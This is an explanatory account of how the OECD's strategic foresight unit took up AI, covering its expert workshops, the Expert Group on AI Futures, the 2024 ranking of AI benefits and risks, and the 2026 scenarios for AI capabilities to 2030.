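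Cormann wrote in May 2026 that members were still being consulted on the programme for 2027–30. No public text of it is known, so it is unclear whether the unit's three priorities will continue. The new programme covers four years instead of two, so the decision will last longer. IOD PARC had recommended a four-year budget cycle, and the Secretariat agreed in its response (OECD, 2023) that a longer cycle would help with planning.

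There is no known outside evaluation of the unit to guide that decision. IOD PARC assessed the OECD as a whole and looked closely at only three areas, which were economic surveillance, labour and employment, and climate change. But its general advice, to pay more attention to the effects of the OECD's work and not just to what it produces, also applies to foresight. The published figures on the unit are mostly counts of people, countries and disruptions. An evaluator would need to find a policy that a government changed because of the unit's work and judge whether the change was an improvement.

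## How AI became part of the unit's work

The unit took up AI gradually. Technology was central to *Virtual Worlds*, one of its three scenarios for 2035, and AI was on the programme of the Government Foresight Community's annual meeting in October 2021. At this stage the unit had only given an outside speaker a platform. Jerome Glenn of the Millennium Project, an international network of futures researchers, told attendees that work should begin on a global system to govern the transition from existing narrow AI to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks. The Millennium Project's *OECD Government Foresight Community meeting mini report* (2021) puts attendance at about 200 and says the idea was warmly received, though the Millennium Project was itself promoting it.

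A year later the unit had a project devoted to AI. On 20 October 2022 the unit, still led by Cass-Beggs, and the AI Unit of the science and technology directorate met with eleven outside experts, including staff from Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI. According to the OECD (2023), the experts agreed that AI could produce critical risks, perhaps existential ones, and that governments should pay attention to them. They expected AI to reach an important milestone when developers combined large models with reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for desired actions, and let the resulting systems act directly on the world, for instance through the internet.

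OpenAI released ChatGPT about six weeks later, so the unit did not take up AI in response to the public excitement that followed. The experts' agreement is less informative, because the OECD had invited specialists in long-term risks. The OECD promised to seek broader views in later workshops.

### The emerging transformations initiative

The workshop was part of an initiative called "Anticipating and Managing Emerging Global Existential Risks". The OECD later replaced "Existential Risks" with "Transformations". The new title can cover benefits as well as dangers, and delegates may have found it easier to support, but no known document explains the change.

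The OECD describes the initiative as an exploration of transformative changes, particularly those associated with AI and biotechnology. The unit's partners are the directorates for Science, Technology and Innovation and for Public Governance. Members oversee the results through the relevant committees. The unit has no committee of its own, so without these partners the work would have no route to delegates.

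In biotechnology, the unit helps the staff of an existing working party study developments that could improve health care or the climate but that people could also misuse. It has also helped the OECD's High Level Risk Forum develop a framework for emerging critical risks, and helped the OECD's regulatory policy staff map the international institutions that deal with risks from new technologies. In each case another part of the OECD is responsible for the subject and the unit contributes its methods, whereas the arrangement for AI is more equal.

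### The Expert Group on AI Futures

On 19 April 2023 Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, spoke at an OECD event on the future of AI. The unit's website attributes the event to an "Expert Group on AI Foresight and Generative AI", which looks like an earlier name for the Expert Group on AI Futures. But the OECD's *AI Futures*, a web page on the joint work, calls the event an "Expert Forum" and dates the Expert Group's first meeting to 13 July 2023, so the April event was probably a forerunner of the group.

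The unit runs the group with OECD.AI, which is part of the science and technology directorate and takes direction from a working party on AI governance made up of national delegates. The OECD's *Expert Group on AI Futures Concept Note* (2023) lists the group's tasks, which include identifying milestones in advanced AI, its medium- and long-term benefits and risks, and policies to shape its development. The note also includes AGI in the group's scope, on the grounds that experts broadly agree somebody should plan for it, though they disagree about its likelihood and timing.

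Russell chairs the group with Francesca Rossi of IBM and Michael Schönstein, a German government official. The OECD planned a meeting every six to eight weeks, but the seventh did not take place until March 2025, twenty months after the first. By June 2024 the group had more than 65 members, and some complained that not everyone could contribute properly at meetings.

### Ten benefits and ten risks

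The group first considered which of AI's possible effects deserved governments' attention. OECD staff drew up 131 items (21 benefits, 43 risks and 67 solutions) from research, earlier events and members' suggestions. Starting in August 2023, they asked members to score each item from 0 to 10 for importance and for actionability. The OECD's *Expert Group on AI Futures Meeting 2 Summary* (2024) defines importance as the size of an effect combined with its probability, and actionability as how much a group of like-minded countries could achieve if they had the political will. Staff also calculated how much members' scores differed.

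A single score for importance is easy to rank, but a likely, moderate harm and an unlikely catastrophe can get the same score. Some members also suspected that people favoured subjects they already knew, such as AI safety. Members noted that risks scored somewhat higher than benefits, and that the survey paid little attention to the speed of change, which affects how well societies can respond.

Hobbs had attended the 2022 workshop while at Longview Philanthropy, a group that advises donors. Now at the unit, he used the results to prepare scenarios. He took the top fifth of items by importance, kept those in the upper half for actionability, and arranged them into desirable and undesirable futures. The desirable futures included countries cooperating on safe AI and many people sharing the benefits, while the undesirable ones included international competition weakening safety standards and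 a few people taking most of the gains. The scenario exercise on 9 November 2023 was meant to look for policies that would lead towards the desirable futures and away from the undesirable ones.

This was closer to planning for a chosen goal than to the open exploration in *Global Scenarios 2035*. Filtering for actionability also removed important problems that looked hard to solve, which are arguably the ones governments most need help with. Still, the OECD (2025) describes the scenarios as a key input to a meeting of its Global Strategy Group on the future of global AI governance.

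By June 2024 the list had shrunk to 125 items, and staff had drafted a report on the ten most important benefits, risks and policy options, with a review of what governments were already doing about them. Members could comment before the draft went to the working party on AI governance (OECD, 2024). The final version, *Assessing potential future artificial intelligence risks, benefits and policy imperatives* (OECD, 2024), came out on 14 November.

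The paper lists faster scientific discovery, higher productivity, better forecasting and decisions, and improved health care and education among AI's benefits. Some of AI's risks are already familiar, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks, disinformation and invasive surveillance. Others could grow much worse as AI advances: races in which companies or countries put speed before safety, systems whose objectives do not match human intentions, failures in critical infrastructure, and too much concentration of power. The paper lists inequality under both benefits and risks, because AI could reduce poverty if its gains are shared widely and deepen it if they are not. The OECD's *AI's potential futures*, a summary of the paper, sets out its ten policy priorities, including clear rules on liability, bans on some harmful uses and investment in safety research.

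Few of these items would have surprised an AI policy official in 2024. Ranking items by experts' scores tends to favour what many of those experts already worry about. The paper is therefore more useful as an agenda for governments than as a way to find futures they have overlooked.

### The disagreement over AGI

At the June 2024 meeting, members disagreed about how much attention to give AGI. Several wanted to examine what governments should do if it arrived by 2027. Others thought that predictions of doom and utopia already took up too much of the debate, and one argued that large technology companies often promoted the subject to attract funding. Another proposed studying "mediocre futures", in which a few AI abilities improve dramatically while existing faults, such as inventing facts, remain.

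In November the group decided to work on scenarios for AI capabilities first and scenarios for particular sectors later. This suited a divided group, since members could work on the same set of scenarios without agreeing on which was most likely. It also suited the unit, because members thought their group could do scenario analysis better than the many other bodies working on AI.

The co-chairs presented a first design in March 2025, with four levels from a plateau to a transformative advance by 2035. According to the OECD (2025), members replied that AI could advance extremely fast and that policymakers needed to know what might happen by 2030. Some also wanted the scenarios to cover politics, economics and regulation, while others warned that too many variables would make the scenarios impossible to compare. The group compromised by starting with technical capabilities and leaving the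 wider context for later.

### Four trajectories to 2030

The resulting paper, *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, came out in February 2026 and used evidence available up to October 2025. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) reviewed research, extended past trends and interviewed nine experts, including Russell and Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal. The Expert Group and several national delegations commented on the work. Hobbs was the main drafter and worked closely with Docherty, also of the unit, and three staff from the science and technology directorate.

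To describe what AI could do, they used the OECD's trial set of nine capability indicators. Six cover language, social interaction, problem solving, creativity, monitoring one's own reasoning, and learning and memory. The other three cover vision, handling objects and acting independently as a robot. Each indicator has five levels, the fifth being roughly human performance. The best systems of late 2024 were at level 2 or 3 on all nine.

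If progress stalls, AI in 2030 is much like AI in 2025. It answers questions well and quickly completes short, clearly defined tasks, but it still invents facts, loses coherence on long tasks and needs detailed instructions. If progress slows, AI matches researchers at structured reasoning in mathematics and science and completes computer tasks that take people hours or days. People still define the tasks and review important decisions, and robots work mostly in controlled places such as warehouses.

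If progress continues at its recent pace, AI can complete many month-long professional projects that need only a computer, under general human direction. It approximates learning on the job through large memories and frequent retraining, but does less well in complicated physical and social settings. If progress accelerates, AI matches or surpasses people at most or all cognitive work, learns continually, and can pursue broad goals and revise them. Robots do complex work in many industries, though most are still less capable than people.

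The team also estimated the longest tasks that AI could complete at least half the time, measuring length by how long a human expert would need. It took the starting figures from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. For software engineering the starting point was 137 minutes, with a doubling every seven months.

| Scenario | Assumed trend | Software task in mid-2030 | Capability levels | Historical parallel |
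|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | One more doubling, then a plateau | 4 hours | 2 to 3 | Speed of passenger aircraft after 1960 |
| Progress slows | Each doubling takes 30 per cent longer | 2 days | 2 to 4 | Discovery of antibiotics after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | A doubling every seven months | 24 days | 3 to 4 | Steady growth in the power of computer chips |
| Progress accelerates | Each doubling comes 10 per cent faster | More than a month | 4 to 5 | Cost of DNA sequencing, 2000 to 2020 |

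In the continuing scenario, eight doublings turn 137 minutes into about 35,000 minutes, which is 24 days only if work continues around the clock. At 40 hours a week, it is more than 14 weeks of human work, much longer than the month-long projects in the team's description of the scenario. The accelerating scenario depends heavily on how much faster each doubling comes, a figure the team calls relatively arbitrary. At 30 per cent, the scenario would arrive in 2027, and at 3 per cent, in 2034.

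Which path AI takes depends partly on whether larger models keep bringing large gains. Hobbs and colleagues cite estimates that developers could find enough chips, data and electricity to keep expanding at the current rate until about 2030. A single training run might by then need 6 gigawatts, almost a third of what all American data centres use today. AI's path also depends on whether training in step-by-step reasoning helps outside mathematics and programming, where a computer can easily check the answers.

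A third uncertainty is how much AI will speed up its own development. In one set of trials, AI assistants helped programmers complete 26 per cent more tasks, but in another they slowed experienced developers by about 20 per cent.

The experts' own expectations for 2030 fell within the slowing and continuing scenarios, but all of them thought a wide range of outcomes plausible. The first design included an assessment of each scenario's likelihood, but Hobbs and colleagues assigned no probabilities and concluded that the evidence could not rule out any of the four. This reflects the uncertainty, but it does not help a finance minister decide how much to spend on preparing for each one. The scenarios are better suited to testing a plan. For example, a ministry designing a ten-year training scheme for office workers could ask whether the scheme would still make sense if AI did most office work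 by 2030.

The evidence behind the scenarios dates quickly. It runs only to October 2025, and the capability levels describe the systems of late 2024. AI's score on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, rose from 2 per cent in 2024 to 20 per cent in 2025. By late 2026, readers needed newer results to judge the four scenarios. The stalling scenario is the easiest to check, because it allows for only one more doubling in the length of tasks AI can complete, which would take about six months at the recent pace. Once AI can complete software tasks much longer than four hours at least half the time, it has passed that scenario's estimate for 2030. Progress could still plateau later. Hobbs and colleagues note that AI could, for example, advance rapidly until 2027 and then stop.

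The scenarios also informed the International AI Safety Report 2026, an assessment of advanced AI led by Bengio. The OECD writes on its page for *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* that the paper "contributed empirical foresight" to the assessment, but does not specify which findings the report used. Hobbs and colleagues, in turn, thank members of the report's writing team for their input. The two publications are therefore not fully independent, so any agreement between them is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be.

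### AI as a tool of foresight

The unit is also interested in what AI can do for foresight itself. In mid-2025 the OECD and the World Economic Forum surveyed 167 foresight practitioners in 55 countries. Two-thirds already used AI in some part of their work, according to the World Economic Forum's *What AI's role in strategic foresight tells us about the future of thinking* (2025). The respondents came from the networks of the two organisations and the Dubai Future Foundation, so the figure may not hold for practitioners in general.

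They used AI mainly to search for signs of change, analyse large amounts of data and help develop scenarios, and they valued the time it saved. A smaller group was trying it as a creative partner. Many worried that AI could invent facts and that it depends on existing knowledge. This dependence is especially serious for foresight, because a disruption worth preparing for may not resemble anything in the data. The World Economic Forum and the OECD also found that data security rules and unclear guidelines could limit the use of AI in the public sector, where most of the unit's audience works.

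The unit also experimented with forecasting in 2024, when it worked with the company Hypermind to estimate the probability of the benefits and risks that the Expert Group had identified. The plan was to compare AI experts' answers with those of "superforecasters", people with a strong record of prediction who need not know much about AI. Kierzenkowski described the method as new to the OECD and the exercise as a test of its usefulness for AI policy.

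By January 2026 Kierzenkowski was also presenting a Hypermind system that uses generative AI and current information to estimate probabilities very quickly. He pointed out that changes in the estimates, as well as their absolute levels, can serve as signals. For example, a government could use a sudden rise in the estimated chance of a trade embargo to decide where to look, even if the estimate itself was unreliable. Used this way, forecasting becomes a form of horizon scanning and competes less with scenarios.

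### A shift or an added strand

The science and technology directorate does most of the OECD's continuing work on AI policy. It runs OECD.AI and supports the delegates who oversee AI governance. The unit has mainly contributed methods. In the 2023 survey, for instance, Jamie Berryhill of OECD.AI presented the scores, and Hobbs developed them into possible futures. The unit also led the forecasting exercise. Its share of the 2024 paper is harder to establish because that paper grew out of a jointly run group. The unit's staff clearly led the drafting of the 2026 paper, but Kierzenkowski shared the strategic direction with the directorate's two most senior officials, and the paper appeared in the OECD's series on AI.

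AI has been one of the unit's most sustained subjects since 2022, under two heads, and some of the unit's most detailed work is about it. The unit has also continued to work on other subjects. A week before the 2026 paper came out, Kierzenkowski divided the unit's work on geopolitical futures into economics, finance, climate security and emerging global transformations. AI belongs mainly to the last area, while the gold project comes under finance and the climate-cooling project under climate security. He was speaking at a hearing on geopolitics, which gave him a reason to emphasise the areas other than AI, but the gold and climate-cooling projects were real commitments with outside backers.

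The unit's three budget priorities do not single out AI either. AI therefore looks like a large addition to the work of a general foresight team. Figures on staff time or spending could change that judgement, because in a small unit even one person working full-time on AI would be a considerable share of the staff.
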